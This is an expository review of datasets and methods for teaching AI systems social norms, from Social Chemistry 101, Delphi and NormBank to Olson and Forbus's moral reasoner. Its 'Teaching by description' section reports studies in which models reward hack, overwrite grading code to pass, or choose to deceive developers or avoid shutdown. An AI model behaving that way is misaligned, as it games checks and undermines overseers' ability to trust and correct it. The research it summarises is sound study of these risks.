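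None of the questions is about how often people do the action. Agreement can be mistaken for a frequency because the answers are percentages. But for the rule that it is wrong to copy someone's answers in an exam, "over 90%" would mean that nearly everybody thinks copying is wrong, not that hardly anybody does it.

The social judgement is the opinion of whoever wrote the rule. Forbes and colleagues told workers to transcribe it even if they disagreed, and to record any disagreement in the agreement rating. That rating is one person's guess about what others think, so it can be wrong, just as the Oregon landlords were wrong about each other. The rating also depends on who is guessing. When 50 workers rated each of 400 rules, women and city residents tended to expect more agreement with the same judgement.

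Cultural pressure is closest to an injunctive norm. Forbes and colleagues link it to descriptive norms, but they define those as what people are socially influenced to do, rather than what most people do. A programmer who relied on the word "descriptive" and copied cultural pressure into the prevalence slot of a norm frame would record strong pressure against cheating as a claim that students rarely cheat.

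Pressure is also the better guide to whether an action is required or merely permitted. The label "Expected / OK" covers both, and the instructions give wearing clothes as an example of it. The pressure scale separates the two. Its example for "strong pressure for" is wearing clothes in public, and its example for "discretionary" is reading before bed.

Forbes and colleagues trained several language models to write rules for new situations. Human raters gave T5's rules an average of 2.78 out of 3 for relevance, compared with 1.25 for rules picked at random. The models did worse when they had to write a rule that matched given attributes. The largest, GPT-2 XL, had an F1 score of 0.51 for social judgement and 0.42 for cultural pressure. For how many people would agree with the rule, it scored 0.38, slightly below the 0.41 for randomly chosen rules. These results are old and are limited evidence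 of what current models can do, but they show that a model could write a fitting rule without estimating well how many people would accept it.

### Delphi

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a system that answers moral questions directly. The researchers trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million examples. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry 101, and the rest from three smaller collections of moral stories, clear-cut ethical cases and biased remarks. According to an earlier paper on Delphi, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the researchers kept the crowd workers' judgements unchanged and used templates to turn them into questions and answers. Social Chemistry has only 292,000 rules, so many of the examples must be variations on the same rules.

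Each record pairs a situation or statement with a judgement. For example, "saying that we should not lower our standards just to hire women" is paired with "problematic". Delphi is a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters that answers new queries with a yes or no or a short phrase. Its answer to "killing a bear" is "it's wrong". The answer changes to "it's okay" if the purpose is to save a child, but is "it's wrong" if the purpose is to please a child.

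On examples held back from training, Delphi matched the workers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4 and 60.2 per cent for GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models need to be taught morals explicitly. But part of the gap probably comes from Delphi's training on how these workers label things, because GPT-3 rose to 82.8 per cent when it was given at most a few dozen examples. The comparison is also dated, since all the other models came out before 2025.

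Delphi's answers leave unclear whether they describe what people usually do or what they approve of. It labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. "Rude" expresses disapproval, but "normal" could mean either common or acceptable. Delphi also labels eating with the left hand in India "normal", although people there consider it unclean, and it is unclear whether the error concerns what people in India do or what they object to.

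Jiang and colleagues ran one test that comes close to separating "is" from "ought". They combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property", and Delphi disagreed in 1.3 per cent of cases. When they changed the wording to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2 per cent, which they take as a sign that Delphi has learned what people aspire to. The test shows that Delphi is sensitive to the word "should", but not that it can tell a common practice from an approved one, because "poor people have the right to own property" can itself be a moral claim and doesn't describe what anyone does.

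### From opinions to verdicts

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi to the public online in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily prompted racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as "okay", but not $15 billion. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept conditions before asking anything.

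Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argued that better accuracy would not solve the problem, because the task was a mistake. A survey of moral opinions describes a population's views, whereas a moral judgement ranks one way of acting above another. A system that answers "it's wrong" is therefore prescribing, whatever its makers intend. A survey can report conflicting opinions as data, but a system that combined them into moral verdicts would contradict itself.

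Talat and colleagues compare the approach to a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to the true weight. Averaging worked there because the ox had a weight to estimate, and they deny that morality is an empirical question of this kind. They point out that in parts of Europe a majority holds prejudices against Roma people, which a model trained on majority opinion could learn. Societies have given up such views in the past through argument, and a model that simply gives verdicts leaves no room for argument.

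They also object that Delphi treats different kinds of judgement as one. It says "you shouldn't" drink coffee if you are Mormon or if you are pregnant, although the first judgement presumably reflects a religious rule and the second a health risk. It also calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral.

The 2025 paper contains material for a reply. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts the judgements of particular participants, and that they published those judgements without necessarily endorsing them. Their approach follows the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. They argue that starting from such judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own values than starting from principles. They defend the broad range of norms by citing psychologists who see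 no coherent line between moral and conventional ones. That may justify including table manners alongside theft, but it doesn't justify including soy milk.

Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. Whether these workers would call an action wrong is a factual question, like how much the ox weighs. Talat and colleagues say no poll can settle whether the action is wrong. When Delphi outputs "it's wrong", the user can't tell from the words which of the two questions it has answered.

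The answer also hides how far the workers disagree. Talat and colleagues assume that training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here sₙ is a situation, jₙ is the judgement a worker gave, and p is the probability the model assigns to that judgement. At best, the model's probabilities match the shares of workers who would give each judgement. Suppose 60 per cent would call some behaviour okay and 40 per cent would call it rude. The model may have learned this split, but a user will see only "it's okay" if the system shows just the most likely answer.

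Delphi could instead answer that about 60 per cent of American crowd workers would accept the behaviour. This would meet much of the objection, since a survey could test that claim about a population. But it would not help when a machine acts on the prediction, because the predicted opinion then works as a rule, with or without a disclaimer. For example, Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-generated stories, and other researchers used it to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions.

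Jiang and colleagues accept, as Rawls later did, that opinions sometimes need correcting, and they built two revised versions. For the first, Delphi+, they collected new judgements on queries that the public demo had got wrong, which reduced disagreement with the human rights statements from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. The second adds general principles. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it breaks the description into parts and paraphrases it, then collects Delphi's judgement of each piece. It adds judgements based on ten moral rules, such as a rule against killing, and looks for the overall answer that best fits all these judgements. The researchers took the ten rules from a philosophical theory of common morality rather than from the workers' judgements, so at that point they were deciding what the system ought to say.

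### Expected, okay and unexpected

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NormBank*, tried to avoid moral verdicts by asking what people expect. (NormBank is unrelated to Delphi's training data, despite its name.) They gave workers a setting and a behaviour, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and asked when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. The usual procedure is the reverse, describing a situation and asking for a rule. Many of the behaviours and roles came from GPT-3. Workers described the circumstances by choosing constraints from menus or typing their own. These could specify a person's role or age, what else the person was doing, the country or the weather. NormBank contains 155,000 norms, with an average of 2.6 constraints each.

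Unlike the norm frame, these records can specify who performs the behaviour. Drinking coffee is fine for a customer in a café but not for a barista working there, and it is out of place for a child in a classroom. Small details can reverse a norm. A young child may dance in a hospital waiting room, but people would not expect it of an adult visiting a dying relative.

The labels are less precise than the circumstances because Ziems and colleagues define each label in two ways, and a worker could apply it under either definition.

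| Label | By duty or approval | By probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Required by duty | Very likely |
| Okay | Permitted | Moderately likely |
| Unexpected | Forbidden, stigmatised or taboo | Very unlikely |

As a result, records with the same label can mean different things. NormBank lists talking about sex in a café as unexpected for a barista, and growing tomatoes in a garden as unexpected when it is freezing and the person isn't using a greenhouse. Customers might well complain about the barista, but nobody would disapprove of the gardener, even though the tomatoes would die.

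Sometimes probability and approval lead to different labels. Hotel guests on the tenth floor nearly always take the lift, so taking it is "expected" by probability, but they are free to use the stairs, so it is only "okay" by approval. The workers' qualifying test ruled out giving a behaviour both of these labels in the same circumstances. The conflict is worse for eating on the overnight coach. Half of the passengers eat, so eating is "okay" by probability, but most of them think that one should not, so it is "unexpected" by approval. Whichever label the worker picks, a learner gets only one of the two judgements and can't tell which.

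Ziems and colleagues stress that their norms describe observable patterns, and they require users to confirm that NormBank is not a source of advice. The collection is therefore descriptive in that it reports what people expect without endorsing it. But not every entry is a descriptive norm, because words such as "duty" and "taboo" are about approval.

The best of three small models predicted the label for new combinations of setting and behaviour with 75.4 per cent accuracy. Ziems and colleagues also had models describe the circumstances in which a label would apply. Raters judged 46 per cent of the descriptions correct for BART, the best model the researchers had trained, and 61 per cent for a version of GPT-3. All of these models are now old, so the more lasting result is that raters judged only 55 per cent of the human workers' own descriptions correct. The researchers attribute this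 to differences in knowledge and outlook. For example, one worker knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year, while another marked this custom as unexpected. The double definitions may have added to the disagreement, but the study did not test this.

### What the labels can tell apart

The table compares the four collections. For Delphi, it refers to the short judgements on which the researchers trained it.

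| Collection | What the label records | What it can tell apart | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting norm base | What people say one must or must not do in a scene | The rules of one place from those of another | A rule that people obey from one that they ignore |
| Social Chemistry 101 | The rule-writer's judgement, with a worker's estimates of agreement and pressure | A controversial judgement from a widely shared one | A common offence from a rare one |
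| Delphi | A worker's judgement in a few words | The same act done for different purposes | "Normal" as a habit from "normal" as approved, or a shared view from a personal one |
| NormBank | A worker's expectation, based on duty or probability | The same act by people in different roles | A forbidden act from one that is merely unlikely |

Anyone merging these collections would first have to convert the labels, because the same word can mean different things. "Expected" is at the top of NormBank's scale but in the middle of Social Chemistry's, where it shares a label with "OK". Even after conversion, the merged data would not reliably measure how common a behavior is, because only NormBank's labels take this into account, and they combine it with approval.

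Counting how often a behaviour appears in the texts would not show how common it is either, because people write to Reddit or Dear Abby about quarrels and secrets, not about the many times they waited quietly in a queue.

### Whose judgements they are

A very large collection of judgements can still come from few people. Only 137 workers wrote the rules in Social Chemistry 101, an average of more than 2,000 each. Of these workers, 89 per cent identified as white and 94 per cent had spent at least ten years in the United States. About 1.5 million of Delphi's 1.7 million training examples come from that collection, and therefore from the same small group.

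NormBank's menus include 195 countries, but all of its workers lived in the United States. A record about Cambodia therefore shows what somebody in America believes Cambodians expect. The belief may be correct, as it was for the worker who knew about the New Year custom, but a learner should store it as an outsider's report. Malle and colleagues avoid this problem in their plan for the Norm Learning Game, where teachers come from the community in which the robot will work.

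Researchers could record frequency as well with little extra work. Social Chemistry's annotators already estimate what portion of people agree with a judgement, and they could also estimate what portion actually do the thing in that situation. People can answer such questions separately, as Bear and Knobe's participants did for cheating in exams. Since these answers are only estimates, researchers should check some of them against observed behaviour.

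People who collect these judgements should also ask each worker, "Do you yourself approve?" If most workers say no but predict that most others would say yes, the norm is like the veil in Bicchieri's example.

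## Training language models on written rules and on descriptions of behaviour

The workers who labelled norms for Social Chemistry 101 or NormBank were at least answering a question, so a learner knows roughly what each label means. Most of the text behind a language model answers no such question. Developers first train the model on a huge mass of websites, books and forum posts, a stage called pretraining, in which it repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Training minimises the same kind of total that Talat and colleagues assumed for Delphi, with the next token in place of a worker's judgement:

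−Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token at position t. The total is low when the model predicts well what the writer wrote next. The formula has no term for whether the writer was reporting a habit, stating a rule, complaining about a breach or making up a story.

The complaint "A man was eating a kebab on the bus again" is evidence that people sometimes eat on the bus and that the writer minds, although it contains no "should". A norm frame keeps these two facts separate. A model may learn both from enough such complaints, but nothing in its training requires it to separate them.

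### What people leave out of writing

Suppose somebody eats on 50 of 1,000 bus rides. Passengers later write about 10 of those rides and only one of the 950 on which nobody ate. Eating would then appear in 10 of the 11 reports, or 91 per cent, although it happened on only 5 per cent of rides. A model that predicted these reports perfectly would have learned the wrong frequency for eating on buses.

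Researchers call this mismatch reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces it to the same principle of Grice's that Olson and Forbus used for "may", since people leave out the obvious when it would tell a hearer nothing new. In large text collections, writers mention an object's colour less often when the object has only one typical colour. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats an example from Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in which news stories mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

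Language models can partly correct for reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked large models, including GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes the bias as only partly overcome for events. Newer models probably do better.

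Norms are a harder case than colours because approval affects what people choose to report. People write about a passenger eating a kebab on the bus because they object to it. The number of written reports of a breach therefore depends on how much people mind as well as how often it happens. To separate the two, a model needs another source, such as a survey or an explicit statement that hardly anyone eats on the bus.

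### Drift from the average towards the ideal

*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's answers about what people do lean towards what people ought to do. To control what the model had learned, the researchers made up a hobby called "glubbing". Each prompt to GPT-4 listed the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. In one version, each figure carried a grade that rose with the hours, and the prompt explained that glubbing was good for health. In another, fewer hours earned better grades. The researchers asked either for the average or for the first number of hours that came to mind, and ran each version a hundred times.

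| Version | Average reported | First number given |
|---|---|---|
| More hours are better | About 45 | 46.7 |
| Fewer hours are better | About 45 | 36.5 |
| Neither end favoured | About 45 | 44.95 |

GPT-4 could report the average accurately whatever the grades were, much as Bear and Knobe's participants could with the invented hunting tool. The first number moved towards the better grades, but it moved five times as far down (8.5 hours) as up (1.7 hours). A simple blend of average and ideal does not predict this difference, because the two sets of grades mirrored each other.

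The researchers also tested 500 real quantities, such as hours of television. In separate conversations, they asked the model for the average, the ideal and simply "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day". For 304 of the 444 usable quantities, or 68 per cent, the answer to the third question was on the ideal side of the average, where chance would give half. They repeated this with other models, including five sizes and generations of Meta's Llama, each before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

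| Model | Ideal side, before further training | Ideal side, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73% | 78% |

Only the 54 per cent result could easily be due to chance. The researchers infer that the drift starts in pretraining and that further training strengthens it. They also think it grows with model size, though every model in the table is now far behind the leading ones.

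The results for real quantities are weaker evidence than they look, because many of these quantities have skewed distributions. If most taxpayers cheat on nothing and a few cheat on thousands of dollars, the average is several hundred dollars, but the typical taxpayer cheats on nothing, which is also the ideal. A model that gave the typical value would fall on the ideal side of the average even if values had no influence on its answer. The same applies to lies told in a week or parking tickets in a year. The researchers also counted only which side of the average an answer fell on, so a tiny shift counted as much as a large one. Skew can't explain the glubbing result, because those hours were distributed symmetrically. But when a prompt praises glubbing and then asks for a number, the answer may be closer to a recommendation than a report.

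A flaw in an earlier version of the study, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), shows how much the results depend on the prompt's wording. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the first number that came to mind about 36 real quantities, and 24 answers fell on the ideal side. But GPT-4 mostly gave a number near three, whatever the question. Its answers averaged 3.7 for the calories a person consumes in a day and 3.35 for the percentage of students who cheat in an exam. GPT-4 put the ideal at zero for about half the quantities, so an automatic "three" often counted as drift towards the ideal. The 2025 version dropped that wording for real quantities.

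The answers about averages and ideals in the earlier version don't have this problem. GPT-4 put the average share of students who cheat at 67 per cent and the ideal at zero, while people asked similar questions in a 2020 study gave 33 and 2 per cent. GPT-4's average may come from news stories about cheating or from surveys in which students admit to it, and the human figure is only a guess too. For hours of television, the two averages almost matched (3.36 and 3.38). The ideals differed more consistently. GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero for 19 quantities, and people did so for only one. Asking for both the average and the ideal would fill both slots of a norm frame, but the answers could still differ from people's.

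In a medical test, GPT-4 played a doctor who estimates a patient's recovery time from four symptoms. For 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, its estimate differed from the average it gave in the direction of the ideal time, which was usually shorter. A hospital that used these estimates to plan its beds would tend to discharge people early. Recovery times are also skewed by a few patients who take very long to recover, so some of this shift may again be the difference between a typical time and the average.

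*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests a different cause. Assistants can often state how likely each answer is, but when a user asks for one answer at a time, the model's probabilities are so lopsided that the answers don't vary as they should. The paper traces this to the training that makes models follow instructions. That would explain why GPT-4 described the glubbing average well but sampled from it badly. It is at most part of the answer, because it doesn't explain why reversing the grades reversed the shift, or why four of the five Llama models drifted before any such training.

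On both accounts, someone who wants to know how common a behaviour is should ask the model for the average or the whole distribution, rather than treat its offhand answers as a sample of what people do. Telling the model to correct its bias is less dependable. The researchers' summary of *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) mentions early attempts with such prompts, which left some of the bias in place.

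### Separate questions about approval

People can approve of an amount that differs from their "ideal" amount. The ideal evening may include less than two hours of television, but few people would disapprove of someone who watched three. To compare the two kinds of norm directly, researchers would need to ask a model how often people do something and, separately, how many of them would object.

*Value Entanglement* (2026) tests whether models conflate different kinds of good by having them rate the morality of actions and the grammaticality of sentences, each from −10 to 10. Researchers could use the same format to test whether models conflate how common a behaviour is with how much people approve of it. The material for *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) includes 80 pairs of options that differ morally, 107 that differ by some other standard, such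 as etiquette or prudence, and 40 that are purely descriptive. With such pairs, researchers can check whether a signal inside a model that seems to track morality responds to any judgement, or only to words like "wrong". Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on which option in a pair was better but much less on how much worse the other was, so a finer scale of disapproval would be hard to check against human answers.

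Language models have learned a good deal about norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compares the errors of models with those of individual people on the same scenarios and finds that the models are more accurate. Some of that advantage may arise because one person's rating includes personal tastes, which tend to cancel out in text by many writers. A model that accurately predicts what people find appropriate might still misjudge how often they do it.

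### Teaching by stated rules

In pretraining, a model learns whatever mixture of habits and rules its training text contains. Developers then use further training, called post-training, to get the behaviour they want, and some of it starts from rules written in plain language. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, describe two such methods as now common at leading laboratories.

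Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. In the first stage, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In deliberative alignment, a later method from OpenAI, developers train the model on worked reasoning that refers to a written policy, so that it can recall the relevant part and apply it before answering.

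Constitutional AI uses the rule mainly to select good answers, and the model learns from those answers, so it could acquire the habit of complying without being able to state the rule. Deliberative alignment also teaches the model the content of the rule, which should help with cases that no example covered. In both methods, the examples show behaviour that already complies, so the common behaviour is also the approved behaviour. This is useful for shaping what the model does, but it does not teach the model how often people outside the training data obey the same rule.

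Some norms are also hard to write down. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes explicit norms, which a community can state exactly in standard language, from implicit ones, which it can't. Laws and proverbs are explicit. How close to stand during a conversation is an implicit norm. People notice when someone gets it wrong, but they share no standard wording for the right distance. A model given a written principle such as "keep a suitable distance" would have to work out what counts as suitable from what it had learned elsewhere.

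### Teaching by description

A developer can also change a model's behaviour without stating any rule. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether training a model on documents about AI systems that reward hack makes it more likely to reward hack, that is, to earn a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task. They presented the work as preliminary.

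Researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents about an imaginary world. In one set, Claude is driven to maximise its reward and often cheats, while in the other it aims to do what users want and never cheats. The documents discussed cheating but did not demonstrate it. Models trained further on one set or the other then did tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults.

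| Model | No added documents | "Claude cheats" | "Claude never cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

These were the most capable models in the study. Results were less consistent in two others, as cheating did not rise in the L model after the first set or fall in the S model after the second. Some of the tasks had vague criteria, such as whether the answer used pretentious language. A stricter test gave the model programming puzzles and grading code that it could overwrite to pass automatically. After light training in how to format its answers, the Haiku model trained on the "Claude cheats" documents tried this in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent without them. The difference is in the same direction as before, but such attempts were very rare.

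More realistic post-training removed most of the effect. Attempts to overwrite the grading code fell to zero or nearly zero, and little of the milder cheating remained. But in a further experiment, the researchers took models whose post-training had suppressed reward-seeking and placed them in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. Reward-seeking rose much more in the models that had earlier been trained on the "Claude cheats" documents, so post-training had hidden the documents' influence without fully removing it.

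Tice and colleagues tested the idea from the start of pretraining. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, showing AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other when the stakes are high. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one aligned with what its developers want and the other misaligned, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered the scenarios in the first column of figures below but not those in the second.

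| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random between two options would score 50 per cent. The first two rows are close to that, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent is weak evidence that stories of bad AI make a model more likely to choose misconduct, and the rise vanished in the other scenarios. The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover. The researchers had the resources for only one training run for each version, and the models were too small to be tested on anything more realistic than a choice between two options.

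All four versions then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target later. Whatever the reason, the result shows that training on reports of misconduct does not always produce misconduct.

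### Whether "is" becomes "ought"

A report that AI systems cheat is a statement about frequency. The experiments show that training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can lead it to behave that way. They do not show that the model has turned an "is" into an "ought", as the children did in the experiment with orange berries. The children judged what was wrong, while these experiments measured only how the models behaved. A model might cheat more often and still classify cheating as impermissible if asked.

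Imitation of a character explains much of this without the model having learned that it ought to behave a certain way. A pretrained model predicts text, and the prompts in the study by Tice and colleagues cast it as an AI assistant. They describe their scenarios as a measure of how the model predicts such an assistant will behave. If its training text is full of assistants that refuse to deceive anyone, the accurate continuation is a refusal. On this account, the model has learned a descriptive norm about how a kind of character behaves, and the prompt tells it to continue as that character. Hu and colleagues' documents were about Claude by name, which fits this account well. Writing the same documents about another company's system would test whether Claude's cheating still rose.

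The documents may also have taught the model more than how often AI systems behave in a certain way. Hu and colleagues gave the imaginary Claude motives as well as habits, and the documents in the other study explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. Explaining why an AI system turned down a chance to deceive its developers is close to stating that it was right to refuse. The good examples could therefore have worked because of the reasons in them, in which case the model was learning from something like instruction.

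The documents are less likely to have worked merely by bringing cheating to the model's attention. Hu and colleagues' two sets used terms related to reward hacking about equally often, yet they moved the behaviour of the XL and Haiku models in opposite directions. Attention did have some influence, because even the documents in which Claude never cheats slightly increased reasoning about how to earn reward. Some of these documents contained the argument that following the user's intent is the best way to earn it.

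Tice and colleagues found that removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent. The removed text ranged from science fiction to technical papers on how AI systems might deceive people, and much of it rightly presented deception as a danger. Warnings may therefore encourage the behaviour they describe, like the old signs in the Petrified Forest. The comparison is loose, because the filter also removed a great deal of neutral text about AI, and no one has tested the warnings separately.

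Other work at Anthropic suggests that what a model learns depends on whether a behaviour is presented as allowed or forbidden, as well as on the behaviour itself. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes models that learned to cheat during training and then misbehaved in other ways. The researchers tried telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. Tice and colleagues cite research on this technique as evidence that giving an explicit context for bad behaviour can stop it from spreading. A model that cheats despite a strict ban practises breaking instructions, which it can then do in many other situations, while a model that cheats with permission practises following them.

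None of these experiments varied frequency and approval independently, as Cialdini and colleagues did with litter. Researchers could train models on four sets of documents in which AI systems cheat often or rarely and people either condemn it or don't mind, leaving out motives and reasons. They would then measure how often each model cheats, its estimate of how often AI systems cheat, and whether it calls cheating permissible. If models only imitate the character described, their cheating should follow the stated frequency whether or not people condemn it. If models infer what is permissible from what is common, those trained on documents where cheating is common should also be more likely to call it permissible, even when the documents condemn it.

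## Deciding which learned norms to act on

A system can record frequency and approval separately and accurately and still learn norms that it should not act on. In his dissertation, Olson tested his learner on everyday norms from psychologists' questionnaires, including the norms that women should not work as mechanical engineers and that men should not work as nurses. A system that learns a community's norms perfectly will learn these too, and hostile teachers can supply worse ones.

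Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, uses Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a warning. Tay learned what to post on Twitter from the people who wrote to it. Within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", though it also posted "I love feminism now". Microsoft took it down on the day of its release. Tay's posts were too inconsistent to show that it had learned any definite norm, but Olson puts the learner he built with Forbus in the same group as Tay because the learner has no standard for rejecting what people tell it. If every passenger said that one should hit the bus driver, it would store hitting the driver as obligatory.

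### True by luck

Olson thinks that learning from testimony alone is flawed in principle, even when the teachers happen to be good. He borrows his argument from the theory of knowledge, where the philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes Gullible Joe, who believes whatever people tell him. Joe's friends tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese. Even if this turned out to be true, Joe would not know it, because he would have believed his friends just as readily if it were false. A scientist who found the cheese with her instruments would know it, because the instruments would have given a different reading if there were no cheese. Joe's belief would be true by luck, meaning that in many similar situations he would form a false belief in the same way.

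Olson applies this to a machine that learns norms only from what people say:

1. Some moral norms, such as the norm against harming others, are true whatever anybody believes.
2. The machine's teachers could easily have said the opposite, because they were trolls, were joking or were tired.
3. The machine would then have believed the opposite.

He concludes that when such a machine has a true moral belief, the belief is true by luck and is not knowledge.

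Olson assumes the first premise and doubts that ethics has much to offer anyone who rejects it. Engineers do not need this premise if they replace "true" with "what the designers would want on reflection". A machine that copies its teachers would also match that standard only by luck. The third premise holds by design for a learner like Olson's.

The second premise is the weakest. Olson supports it by pointing out that no law of nature would have to change for the teachers to say something else. That shows the opposite teaching is possible, but not that it could easily have happened. It could easily happen on Twitter, but most parents in a town would tell their children to hit each other only by an extraordinary coincidence. If each of 11 teachers has an independent one in ten chance of giving the wrong answer, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 3 in 10,000, so a belief based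 on the majority depends little on luck.

This calculation fails when the teachers' errors are correlated, as when trolls organise or a whole community shares a prejudice. The argument is therefore strong against learning from anyone who turns up, but much weaker against learning from many independent people. It also doesn't apply to shared prejudice, because it concerns beliefs that are true by luck, and a machine that picks up a prejudice has a false belief.

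People also learn much of their morality from testimony. A child whose sensible parents have taught her that hitting is wrong seems to know that it is. If relying on testimony meant that she didn't know it, people would also lack most of their factual knowledge, since few have checked what the moon is made of. Olson replies that people can check factual beliefs with their senses but can't perceive that something ought to be done. They can defend a norm only by appealing to a more basic one, until they reach norms that both sides accept without argument.

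However, people can know facts that they have never checked, so the possibility of checking does not explain why the child's belief falls short of knowledge. She may instead lack an understanding of why hitting is wrong. Olson notes that the philosopher Alison Hills separates moral understanding from moral knowledge. Olson would want a child to work out from the value of a person that she should not hit her brother, rather than memorise the verdict. A machine that cannot reason this way cannot recognise a bad teaching or extend a good one to a new case. That is reason enough to give it something besides testimony, whether or not its beliefs are true only by luck.

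### From moral premises to a verdict

The remedy that Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, propose is to add a *moral reasoner* to the learner. It consists of a few moral premises, which they call axioms, a store of facts about the world, and rules for deriving verdicts from the two. The version in Olson's dissertation has seven premises. Six of them forbid something:

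- restricting someone's freedom
- acting unfairly
- keeping people from resources they need
- harming an agent
- lying
- breaking an agreement

The seventh makes it obligatory to help others. The 2023 version lacked the premises about lying and broken agreements.

The most important rule of inference is one that Olson also uses for interpreting a single speaker, by which a prohibition passes from a general act down to all its specific forms. To condemn an act, the reasoner only has to show that it is a form of something on the list. Olson and Forbus give the example of kicking a dog:

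1. The system sets up an imaginary situation containing a kick, a dog that the kick hurts, and someone who does the kicking.
2. It finds in its knowledge base that a dog is a kind of agent, and that kicking an agent is a kind of harming an agent.
3. It concludes that somebody in the situation is harming an agent, so kicking a dog is impermissible.

The verdict depends on facts as well as moral premises. Olson points out that drunk driving is wrong because it harms people, a reason that does not apply in a video game. But in his formula, drunk driving always harms someone. The reasoner therefore cannot weigh a high risk against a low one, which it would need to do to explain why sober driving is allowed even though it also kills people.

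The system may now have two answers about a behaviour, one from the reasoner and one from the community. It adopts the reasoner's verdict if there is one, and otherwise adopts the community's norm. Either way, it keeps its record of what the community believes, which it can use to predict people's behaviour or answer questions about them. The table applies these steps to two norms from a community which teaches that people should kick dogs and should slurp soup straight from the bowl.

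| | Kicking dogs | Slurping soup from the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as the community's view | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Derived by the reasoner | Impermissible, as a kind of harm | Nothing |
| Adopted by the system | Impermissible | Obligatory |

The 2023 paper and the dissertation define the adoption rule differently. In the paper, the system adopts the community's norm only if the reasoner has no verdict of any kind on the behaviour. The dissertation's definition requires only that the reasoner has not derived the *same* status that the community teaches. Suppose the community teaches that kicking dogs is obligatory and the reasoner derives that it is impermissible. Read literally, the dissertation's definition would have the system adopt "impermissible" because the reasoner derived it, and also "obligatory" because the community teaches it and the reasoner did not derive it. Olson's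 experiment probably avoided this problem by naming a behaviour and a context and leaving the status open, but anyone who builds on the definition should use the 2023 wording.

The rule also does not settle which community's norms to follow. A norm qualifies under the dissertation's definition if some group of agents believes it. A delivery robot that has learned the customs of two neighbourhoods could therefore adopt contradictory norms about shoes, unless a designer tells it to follow the norms of the place it is in.

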